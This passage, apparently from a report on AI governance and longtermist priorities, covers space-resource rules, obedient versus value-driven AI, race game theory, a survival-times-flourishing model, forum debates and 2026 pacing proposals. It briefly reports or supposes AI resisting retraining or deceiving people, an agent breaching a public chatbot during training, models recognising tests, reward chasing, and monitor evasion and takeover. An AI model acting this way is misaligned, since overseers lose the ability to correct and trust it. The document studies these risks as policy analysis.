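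MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to delay claims to space and its resources. One proposal would allow missions beyond the Solar System only with broad international agreement. Others would ban private ownership of space resources or require United Nations approval before anybody uses them. The rules could be temporary, or take effect only after a trigger such as an intelligence explosion or a space economy worth 1 per cent of Earth's. People could then use superintelligent advice to decide how to divide space and its resources.

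Waiting seems to do little harm, since probes would need about 30 billion years to reach most of those galaxies, but a delay is hard to enforce against a leader strong enough to ignore it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a clear legal rule would make other countries more likely to intervene while they still could. They also think few people may object if a new treaty requires wide international agreement for interstellar missions, perhaps because the issue currently gets little attention in space law. In 2025 they expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, so the chance to add such a clause could pass soon.

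### Obedience or good values

All these plans depend on AI that does what its controller wants, which many alignment researchers are trying to build. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call this the AGI alignment dilemma. A misaligned AGI might take over, but its owner could not use it to build a dictatorship because it would not reliably follow orders. An aligned AGI would follow orders, even from somebody who wanted to rule the world.

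Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose an AI that people cannot control has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one they can control has a 20 per cent chance of being used to cause one. If researchers raise the chance of control from 50 to 90 per cent, the risk of an AI takeover falls from 20 per cent to 4, and the risk of catastrophic misuse rises from 10 per cent to 18. The total falls from 30 per cent to 22, so the research is still worthwhile. It would not reduce the total if controllable AI were as dangerous as uncontrollable AI.

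Some philosophers doubt that misaligned AI would seek extreme power. Nathaniel Sharadin argues that moderate power is often as useful as extreme power for reaching a goal, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that this depends on the goal. An AI that wants somebody to have fun tonight would gain little from extreme power, but one that wants to maximise pleasure everywhere and for all time can always use more resources. They expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals because such systems are useful.

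Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase misuse, though alignment need not do so in principle. They recommend making systems robust, improving governance and using AI control, which means limiting what a system can do and monitoring it, whether or not its aims are good. Monitoring can catch a scheming employee as well as a scheming AI, unless that employee runs the monitoring.

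Another response is to give AI good values so that it refuses harmful orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could decline to help with extreme attempts to seize power, even legal ones. An army of such AIs would restore the protection that human soldiers provide when they refuse to fire on a crowd.

People who favour obedient AI fear that developers would get an AI's values wrong and be unable to correct them. An AI that trusts its own moral judgement might resist retraining, or deceive people for what it considers their own good. People who favour giving AI good values fear an army of AIs that never refuses an order. They also have to explain who chooses the values, because a developer could present loyalty to itself as a moral principle.

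An AI could combine obedience and good values by following most instructions, refusing to take part in a coup, and never resisting correction or shutdown. It would not act on its own to stop the coup, so if it misjudged a request, its owners would lose its help with a task rather than control of their country. But a plotter who could retrain it could remove the refusal, so it would still need protection against secret changes. Developers also cannot yet guarantee obedience or good values, as Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's tests showed.

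### One careful leader, or no race

Some people accept the dangers of a large lead because they think a close contest is worse. If rivals are only weeks behind, a company that stops to test a system may lose its lead. With a lead of a year, it could spend several months testing each generation of systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and its allies could build a strong lead and use it to slow the most dangerous period. The leader could offer to share power and benefits afterwards, so that rivals had less reason to catch up regardless of the risk.

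On current figures, this would probably gain little time, since a six-and-a-half-month lead would allow one serious pause at most. A country that used the whole lead for safety would lose it. The plan also relies on the leader choosing to slow down once it is ahead, when it is most able to do whatever it likes. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that merging AGI development into a single project could make it easier for people to seize power, even though it could reduce pressure to cut corners.

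Trying to build a lead can also start a race. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the case for racing rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first gets a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who that is, and somebody else is already racing or soon will be. Supporters add that racing would bring the benefits of AGI sooner and that alignment researchers need advanced models to study.

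On this view, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with the payoffs below. Country A's payoff comes first, and only the ranking of the numbers matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

They argue that racing is worth much less than this because it raises the chance of an AI takeover, of misuse and of a war to stop the leader, all of which can harm the winner too. They also doubt that reaching AGI first would let a country dominate everyone else. If these points reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, and of both sides racing from 2 to 0.5, Country A should hold back when it thinks B is less than 50 per cent likely to race. With the original payoffs, it should race even if it is sure that B will not.

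Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense against a rival certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible. A country's choices also affect its rival's, because each new national programme gives the other side a reason to start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour cooperation, possibly supplemented by carefully designed deterrence. Their argument is strongest if inspectors can verify that both sides are holding back. If a secret project could gain a decisive lead in a few months, even a small doubt about the rival would make racing tempting again.

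A leader can lengthen its lead without speeding up its own research. It can protect its models from theft and limit distillation, which the Institute for Progress estimates would give the United States up to another six and a half months. The institute also wants tighter limits on China's access to chips and foreign data centres. These measures leave more time for safety work if the leader uses it for that, but a rival that expects permanent exclusion has more reason to attack or start a crash programme. The leader would therefore also have to make a credible promise to share the benefits, and that promise would have to hold even though the leader might soon be strong enough to break it.

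## Is it better to raise the chance of survival or the value of the future after it?

Even if the winner of an AI race kept its promise to share power, the future could fall far short of its potential. People might spend most resources on things that matter little, or create billions of machines that suffer. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell built a simple model that measures such losses on the same scale as the harm from an AI takeover, so funders can compare them.

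### Surviving times flourishing

The model has two factors. Surviving (S) is the chance that no event before 2100 practically guarantees a future of almost no value. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if people avoid such a catastrophe, as a share of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is one so good that a person would see only a one in 10,000 chance of doing better. On this scale, "almost no value" means within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. Even an AI takeover would probably leave something of value, so if S counted only futures worth exactly nothing, most work to prevent a takeover would count as work on flourishing.

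The expected value of the future is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added together:

expected value = S × (value if people survive) + (1 − S) × (value if they do not)

The last term is close to zero by definition. The first needs a correction, because survivors could still die out after 2100, so MacAskill and Trammell multiply it by the chance that civilisation lasts. They assume that work done today cannot change that chance. It therefore scales every option equally and drops out of any comparison, which leaves:

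expected value ≈ S × F

MacAskill's own views are close to a survival chance above 80 per cent and a future less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one, as he says in MacAskill's introduction to the subject. With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, the expected value is 0.08, and small improvements have these effects:

| Change | New expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Raise S by one percentage point, to 0.81 | 0.081 | 0.001 |
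| Raise F by one percentage point, to 0.11 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| Remove 1% of the shortfall in S, raising it to 0.802 | 0.0802 | 0.0002 |
| Remove 1% of the shortfall in F, raising it to 0.109 | 0.0872 | 0.0072 |

Raising flourishing by one percentage point is worth 8 times as much as raising the chance of survival by one percentage point. Removing 1 per cent of the shortfall in flourishing is worth 36 times as much as removing 1 per cent of the risk of catastrophe. Eliminating that risk entirely would add 2 per cent of the best future's value, as much as raising flourishing (F) from 10 to 12.5 per cent.

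The same comparison works for any S and F. One more point of F adds value in proportion to S, and one more point of S in proportion to F, so the first ratio, flourishing to survival, is S/F. Removing a fixed fraction of the shortfall adds value in proportion to S(1−F) for flourishing and F(1−S) for survival, so the second ratio is S(1−F) / (F(1−S)). MacAskill and Trammell prefer the second ratio because tractability measures the share of a problem that people can solve, so scale should measure the value of solving that share.

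| S | F | One point of F compared with one point of S | 1% of F's shortfall compared with 1% of S's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 9,801 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Both ratios are above 1 when S is larger than F and below 1 when F is larger. MacAskill and Trammell consider the rows from 1.9 to 9,801 reasonable and settle on about 100. The bottom row represents the view that almost any decent future is nearly as good as the best one, which makes survival the bigger problem.

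### How good would a surviving world be?

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares a near-best future to an island that a ship's crew hopes to reach. The crew is more likely to reach it if the island is large, if the ship steers towards it, or if a few sailors can go ahead in small boats. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his co-author on two of the essays, think the island is small and that people probably won't steer towards it.

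One reason to think the future would fall far short of the best possible one, even if humanity survives, is that its value may behave like a product of many factors. One serious mistake would then spoil a future that gets everything else right. If value depended on five factors, for example, and society achieved 60 per cent on each, the future would be worth 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8 per cent of the best one.

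Survivors could lose most of the future's value in several ways. They could be wrong about a moral question, as many people think today's societies are wrong about factory farming. They could mistreat digital minds, which are AI systems or simulated people that have experiences. Digital minds could vastly outnumber people, so their treatment might decide most of the future's value. Survivors could also leave most of the reachable stars unused, or use them for something much less valuable than they could have.

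Wasted resources matter most if value grows in proportion to resources. Reachable space holds about 10²² stars, so on this view a perfect society that never left the solar system would achieve almost none of the possible value. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI researcher and philanthropic adviser Tyler John expected people's descendants to use nearly all the energy in the universe and still achieve only about a millionth of its potential value. He thought they would use it for copies of human brains or for digital slaves, because people love human things most.

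MacAskill found this too pessimistic because some people might come to share John's values, and John could trade with those who did not. John conceded that people with values close to his might control 1/600 of all resources, which would be more than a thousand times better than his own estimate.

MacAskill also described the strongest reason to think F is high. He imagines a "common-sense eutopia", in which a very large and happy population lives in the solar system, free and at peace, until the Sun dies in about five billion years. He asked whether a person should swap this for a 10 per cent chance of a eutopia 20 times the size and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. The gamble offers twice as much value on average, but he thought there was something wrong with taking it. If that intuition is right, value has an upper limit, and he thinks a common-sense eutopia would reach more than half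 of it. He admitted that such views also have serious problems, and that he had no positive view he was excited about.

Others expected moral agreement to make the future better. One participant argued that factory farming continues partly because ending it is costly, and that people would come to condemn it once they no longer ate its products. Better information would also settle some disputes that rest on factual mistakes. MacAskill doubted that people would both reach the correct moral views and act on them.

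Someone who gives equal weight to F = 0.1 and F = 0.9 should use their average, 0.5. If S is 0.8, the ratios are then 1.6 and 4, so flourishing still has the greater scale, but by much less than a factor of 36. Averaging assumes that the moral views behind the two values of F measure value in the same units, which philosophers dispute.

### Digital minds and futures worse than nothing

MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive. If the average future were worse than no future, raising the chance of survival would do harm. Several voters in the forum's debate feared this, and Tremlett (2025) collected their reasons in *Discussion Thread*. One voter, Charlie Harrison, compared digital minds to livestock and argued that if people treat them the same way, the expected value of the future could be very bad.

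Another voter in the *Discussion Thread* thought slavery might be an even better comparison, because people would create digital minds to do useful work and might restrict their freedom to keep them useful. A third replied that animals and human slaves did not evolve for the work people force on them, whereas engineers could design a machine to be content with its job. This is only partly reassuring, because productivity could come from better chips and data without any gain in happiness, and engineers might not know whether a system was conscious. The third voter still thought suffering minds were at least half as likely as generally happy ones.

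The answer also depends on how much weight suffering gets. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill estimates that, given moral uncertainty, it should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness. A future with one unit of suffering for every ten units of happiness would keep 60 per cent of the value of its happiness at a weight of 4, and would be worth nothing at a weight of 10. He still suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering, because he expects suffering, whether deliberate or accidental, to be less common than missed opportunities and harder to reduce. People who give suffering more weight than he does have a good reason to work on flourishing, but on different parts of it.

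### The worlds that need rescuing

A world that narrowly escapes catastrophe is probably worse run than one that was never in danger. Trammell made this point in 2018, and MacAskill and he illustrate it with a world that is equally likely to be in either of two states:

| | Well run | Badly run |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future if people survive | 19% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 2% | 38% |

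On average, the future is worth 10 per cent and the risk is 20 per cent. Suppose somebody prevents a catastrophe. The risk is 38 per cent in the badly run state and 2 per cent in the well-run state, so the chance that the world is badly run is 38/(38+2), or 95 per cent. The expected value of the future saved is therefore 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19, or 1.9 per cent, about a fifth of the 10 per cent average.

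The effect is large because the two states differ so much. If the risks were 15 and 25 per cent, and the futures were worth 12 and 8 per cent, the averages would be the same, but the rescued future would be worth 9.5 per cent, only slightly less than the average of 10.

The risk of an AI takeover and the value of the future without one could also rise together. If AI software could become far more efficient than anyone realises, AI would improve faster and a takeover would be more likely, but the same chips could support a far better future. MacAskill and Trammell think this effect is probably weaker than the one in their example, though they call the question debatable.

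They also argue that human extinction would be a smaller loss because another civilisation might take our place. If people died out but other animals survived, they think another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. They think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. The possibility of alien settlement also lowers F slightly. By their formula, an F of 10 per cent falls to 7.7 per cent if aliens would otherwise have used half of the resources that Earth's descendants would use.

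### Neglected, but perhaps hard to change

MacAskill and Trammell's rough guess is that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. Their main argument is that most people want to stay alive, while hardly anyone has a similar desire to see distant stars put to good use. US agencies value preventing one death at around 10 million dollars, which implies that Americans would pay more than a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. They do not expect anybody to spend that much, but they think some of this demand will appear as the dangers become obvious.

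Christopher Clay and Toby Tremlett, who organised the debate, doubted the calculation. Officials use the figure to choose between ordinary safety measures, and governments spend far more to save a life in air transport than in disease prevention. The figure may therefore be a poor guide to what a country would pay to avoid extinction. Another participant pointed out that almost every political movement tries to improve the future. But few of them plan for a world with AGI, and campaigners against autocracy rarely work on AI-enabled coups, so narrower problems can be neglected even in a field where many people work.

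According to MacAskill and Trammell, if the case for flourishing fails, tractability is probably the reason. They guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival. A company can invest in alignment, and a foundation can stockpile protective equipment against pandemics, without anyone else's agreement. Establishing AI rights and dividing up space require laws, and often treaties. Some improvements would also disadvantage people alive now, who may prefer to own digital workers rather than give them rights. Work on the most distant questions is also less valuable because later AI may do it better.

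They think that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out. The range is wide, though, since 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable combine to anything from a tenth to ten times:

| S | F | Advantage in scale | Flourishing work compared with survival work, all factors included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 36 | 3.6 to 360 times as valuable |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 to 90 times |
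| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.04 to 4 times |

With their preferred scale advantage of 100, the range would be 10 to 1,000. They conclude, much more cautiously, that the two kinds of work are at least "in the same ballpark", which suggests that they do not fully trust the multiplication either.

They do offer reasons for optimism. If each doubling of resources solves 10 per cent of an ordinary problem, solving 10 per cent of a problem ten times less tractable would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, and they think few problems are that hard. Ten years ago, work on AI takeover also seemed intractable, and they were sceptical of it. Then researchers clarified the problem and founded organisations that could use money well.

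This comparison with AI safety is encouraging, but people already agreed that an AI takeover would be bad. Tremlett voted for survival partly because visions of the future that he would have accepted a century ago would probably look wrong to him today. Even a problem that is easy to influence can be hard to improve. If an effort to improve society's values has a 55 per cent chance of making them better and a 45 per cent chance of making them equally worse, its expected benefit is a tenth of what it would be if it always helped.

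### What participants voted on in March 2025

The EA Forum held its *Existential Choices Debate Week* from 17 to 23 March 2025. Participants rated how much they agreed that the next talented person or funder would do more good by lowering the risk of "our" extinction than by improving the futures in which "we" survive.

A footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AI. Under this definition, "we" would not be extinct if AI killed everyone and went on to build a civilisation. In Tremlett's symposium, Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense at far less than 1 per cent this century, because he struggled to imagine a disaster that would destroy AI as well as humanity. MacAskill gave 1 to 5 per cent, including disasters after which no intelligent species would ever evolve again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global halt to advanced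 AI, said about 90 per cent, because he did not think an AI that wiped out humanity would count as life or matter morally.

The definition also moved most alignment work to the other side of the debate. In the model, preventing an AI takeover that destroys nearly all value raises S. On the forum, it usually counted as improving a future in which "we" survive. MacAskill proposed replacing the either/or question with four aims:

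- making sure that Earth-originating intelligent life has a future at all;
- making futures under human control better;
- making futures under AI control better;
- making it more likely that people stay in control.

Some voters ignored the footnote, and during the week Tremlett considered rewriting it so that a takeover by AI without consciousness would count as extinction. The organisers' wrap-up, *Best of*, presents the final vote as an image. Voters who posted explanations differed widely. John placed himself 36 per cent of the way towards disagreement, and another participant went almost all the way. In Tremlett's thread, Buck wrote that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable, a view that several other voters shared. Since people attached different meanings to "extinction", even an exact tally would not show how many favoured work on the value of the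 future over work on survival.

MacAskill thought it at least 80 per cent likely that an AI takeover would leave many conscious AI systems. If their lives had substantial value, some takeovers would count as poor futures instead of catastrophes. That would raise the model's S, the chance of survival, and lower F, the value of the future given survival.

### Do better values last?

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, raised the objection that bears most directly on F. Extinction is permanent, whereas later generations can undo a change in values or institutions, so the effects of such a change may fade. He therefore asked whether the case for better futures depends on something locking in values soon.

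Suppose the effect of a reform fades by 2 per cent a year. If lock-in comes after 30 years, 55 per cent of the effect remains and becomes permanent, compared with 0.004 per cent if it comes after 500 years.

MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is "quite a bit more likely than extinction this century". He had in mind regimes that AGI keeps in place and star systems that settlers can defend. He added that a change can matter without lasting if it influences a later event with lasting effects. Rules on digital rights or space could matter in this way. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he said he had not thought about it much.

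A 10 per cent chance of lock-in would easily meet the standard in MacAskill's reply, because he had put the chance of extinction in the broad sense at only 1 to 5 per cent. But if reforms mattered only when lock-in followed, a 10 per cent chance would cut the 36-fold advantage in scale to 3.6-fold. The case therefore depends on how likely lock-in is, and on whether today's reforms would still have any influence when it happened.

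Raising the chance of survival is enormously valuable only on a similar assumption, that the risk of catastrophe later falls. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent in every century, a civilisation that survived this one would last only about four more on average. Mogensen noted that the argument for caring so much about the far future depends heavily on danger falling after a "time of perils". In the model, high risk in later centuries would reduce the value of both kinds of work, but reforms could fade even if civilisation survived.

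### If catastrophe is likely, or near

Colbourn thought there was more than a 70 per cent chance of superintelligence within five years, and about a 90 per cent chance that it would kill everyone. People with such views use a much smaller S. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 members of the public, surveyed before and after a discussion, gave a median risk of 70 per cent afterwards, assuming that AI development goes unimpeded. They had come to an event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so their estimates are poor evidence of the true risk. If the median were right, S would be 0.3, and with F at 0.1 the ratios would be 3 and 3.9. With S also at 0.1, both ratios would be 1.

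Even a low S therefore gives survival the greater scale only if S is below F. John made this point to Colbourn with an extreme example in which the risk is 90 per cent and the best futures are 1,000 times better than the default one. He concluded that survival work would have to be ten times as tractable to deserve priority. That figure is too low, because the model's second ratio is 111 when S is 0.1 and F is 0.001.

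Colbourn's better argument was that if extinction is a few years away, work on institutions and values will not help in time, and nobody has shown that people can align a superintelligence. The ratios measure how much is at stake, not whether anyone can act soon enough. John answered that alignment might be either easy or hopeless, in which case extra work on it would change little. His answer fails if there is a good chance that alignment is difficult but possible, and most alignment researchers work on that assumption.

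The interests of people alive today give reasons for both priorities. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to them generally favour survival. John thinks that better futures have far greater expected value, but he spends more of his resources on reducing extinction risk, partly because "I'd really prefer not to die in my 30s". A person can reasonably give weight to that preference without changing any number in the model.

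Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, also starts with people's interests but reaches the opposite conclusion. He sees no benefit in creating a happy person for that person's own sake. On this view, extinction would harm the billions of people it killed, but it would not wrong anyone who never came to exist. If humanity survives, though, a vast number of future beings will exist, and he wants their lives to go well, so he would put flourishing first.

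Mogensen answered with four imaginary outcomes. The numbers show how well each person's life goes, and a dash means that the person never exists.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B and C seem equally good, because both contain three people with the same set of welfare levels. C and D contain the same people and have the same total welfare, so a utilitarian would call them equally good. (Mogensen said that D was better, but both totals are 9, and the argument works either way.) D differs from A only by one extra happy person. If creating happy people is neutral, D is no better than A, so B cannot be better than A. But in B, two good lives replace one not worth living, and Mogensen found it absurd to deny that this is an improvement. St Jules found the example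 compelling evidence against a single ranking of outcomes, but he kept his view that ethics starts from what is good for each individual.

### What the April 2026 discussion added

Tremlett's *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026) brought the essays back to the forum. Moorhouse narrowed some of their claims when he answered questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse*. He warned that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value might sound barren but could still be far better than today's world. He and MacAskill had left out futures that are worse than nothing to keep the argument focused, though he did not consider them very unlikely.

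He also said that the strongest version of longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future matter overwhelmingly, rarely decided his priorities among Forethought's topics. Power grabs and the treatment of digital minds could matter enormously within people's own lifetimes. Basing the case on these nearer effects makes it less dependent on permanent lock-in, but it also leaves out the astronomical stakes that produce a ratio of 36.

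Moorhouse agreed with a critic that nobody should expect binding space treaties to hold, though he thought some policies would not need treaties. Forethought was still studying space governance, partly because orbital data centres and satellites could affect AI development and security, but Moorhouse did not think it should become the next big cause. This is a notable concession on tractability, since space governance is one of MacAskill's main examples of neglected work.

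Moorhouse described a disagreement about what flourishing means. Some people think a great future must remain recognisably human, while others think it would have to be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. Both groups want to avoid an obvious AI catastrophe, but a step that raises F in one group's view could lower it in the other's.

Participants in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* also disagreed about when to pause AI development. One argued for pausing immediately, so that people could work out how to make AI systems competent moral advisers before those systems influenced the transition. Another replied that a pause in two years might be perhaps ten times as useful, because more capable AI could help with the work. The first answered that AI might speed up science and persuasion more than philosophy, so waiting could leave people relying on AI that was better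 at convincing them than at being right.

The longest challenge came from a reader who preferred making steady improvements to aiming for a near-best future. If people will probably miss that future anyway, the reader asked, why not aim for a very good society that is easier to reach and keep? Moorhouse agreed that it could be wrong to centralise power in the hope that whoever held it would choose well. He hoped the two approaches would usually lead to similar actions, since concentrated power looks bad under both. The reader cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement can lie in the opposite direction from the ideal.

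## Which work helps with both kinds of risk, and where do they conflict?

Grants fund particular projects, such as a team of auditors or a draft treaty, and a single project can affect both the chance of an AI takeover and what happens if people avoid one. The table gives a rough judgement of eight kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Arrival risks | Later risks |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Helps most | Mixed, since an obedient AI also obeys a dictator |
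| Laboratory security | Helps | Helps if it also restrains the laboratory's leaders |
| Slowing development | Helps if rivals slow down too | Gives institutions time, but does little about who holds power |
| Transparency and outside audits | Helps | Helps |
| AI for reasoning and coordination | Helps a little, and may add dangerous abilities | Could help a great deal |
| Limits on who can direct powerful AI | Helps a little | Helps most against coups |
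| A single multilateral project | Helps by ending the race | Depends on who governs it |
| Legal rights for AI | Uncertain | Uncertain, and hard to reverse |

### Audits, security and better advice

Outside audits are the safest choice for a funder who cannot decide between the two periods. An auditor checking whether a model has hidden aims of its own can use many of the same records and tests to find out whether it was secretly trained to serve someone's interests.

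Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the commitment but says the evaluators are not getting full access, because the companies have intellectual property to hide. He also thinks a company could easily game a written risk report. By his account, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept its own separate policy.

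A company's own monitoring cannot replace outside oversight. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents working at once, and that its monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is over 21,000 blocked decisions, but it does not show how many bad ones got through. Software that monitors agents also might not catch an executive who gave them an improper order.

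Audit rules can also miss dangerous models if they apply only above a certain amount of training compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. Anthropic now suggests a threshold of 10²⁵. Any rule based only on size could still miss a small model that an official had trained to be loyal to him.

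Better security makes it harder for an AI system to escape and for a foreign government to steal it. The later risks also call for security that limits even senior executives' access, as Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends. Without those limits, tight security could help insiders plotting to seize power, because it keeps out people who might notice what they are doing. Requiring several people to approve sensitive orders also gives some protection against an AI takeover, since an AI agent that forged one person's approval would still need the others'.

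Tools for fact-checking, forecasting and negotiation could help governments make almost every decision that follows the arrival of transformative AI. Their effect on the risks at arrival is harder to judge, because a system that accurately forecasts how officials will react would also be better at manipulating them. Funders can reduce this danger by paying for narrow tools whose answers people can check.

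### Pauses and waiting periods

People on both sides of the debate often support slowing AI development. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Two leading companies have since held back some of their work.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that links the pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an agent got into a public chatbot service during a training task.

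Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, which recovers part of the lost time, and that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security.

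Both pauses were aimed at arrival risks and did little about later ones. Eleven days is too short for a legislature to write a law on AI soldiers, for example. Six weeks is about a fifth of the estimated six-and-a-half-month American lead over China, so a few more delays of that length would use up much of the lead if Chinese developers kept their pace.

A recurring delay would be more useful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and safeguards before companies exceed set levels of capability. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day trial wait, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

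Suppose a company produces a new generation of AI models every three months. A 90-day wait would cut the number of generations in a year from four to two, while a 14-day wait would leave about three and a half. The effect would be smaller if staff kept working on the successor with the previous model during the wait. Still, a wait before every generation would give outsiders a regular chance to examine each system and make a runaway lead less likely.

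Amodei would also let public agencies or licensed testers block dangerous models. This helps prevent a takeover, but it gives the state a new power, and officials who could block a model's release might keep the model for themselves. Courts and legislators would therefore need to see the test results too.

Others want less company influence, or no superintelligence at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company is winning the race whose rules he wants to help write. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban that held would remove the dangers that require superintelligence, including the fastest scramble for space. But weaker AI could still help a president remove disobedient officials, or replace enough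 workers to reduce voters' power.

### A cap on capability

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes measuring AI progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. Assuming natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91, about GPT-4's score on OpenAI's main test set, means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 2.5 equally likely pieces of text.

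Pachocki wants developers to agree on a loss they will not go below until they can monitor their models well enough. One milestone might be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that striking abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared below a loss of 0.8, which OpenAI did not foresee, and that he expects more surprises between 0.7 and 0.68. He also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in training, which is a reason to be cautious about leaving the later problems to AI.

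On 30 November, Altman and Brockman extended the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They want limits on how far AI may exceed people, and those limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

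Of the slowing proposals, this one bears most directly on later risks, because it covers the case in which alignment succeeds. But its first limit would concern monitoring. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that society will "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, and nobody has yet proposed a number. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman also do not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

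Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his company's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but he objected to using loss as the limit. Loss describes a model after its first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to make the model much better at solving problems and writing code, and this does not show up in the loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of four OpenAI models:

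| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that a limit on the first stage of training could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong aims. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models had lower misalignment scores than its smaller ones, though this is hard to interpret because the models are getting better at recognising tests.

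Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight models whose first stage of training was equally good, capability still rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading companies, a year's gains would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, since companies under a cap would put more effort into the other stages.

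Kaplan prefers a combination of measures: tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, tracking how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build the next. This combination would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder to agree on. The embedded auditors and the delay would also make secret internal use more difficult.

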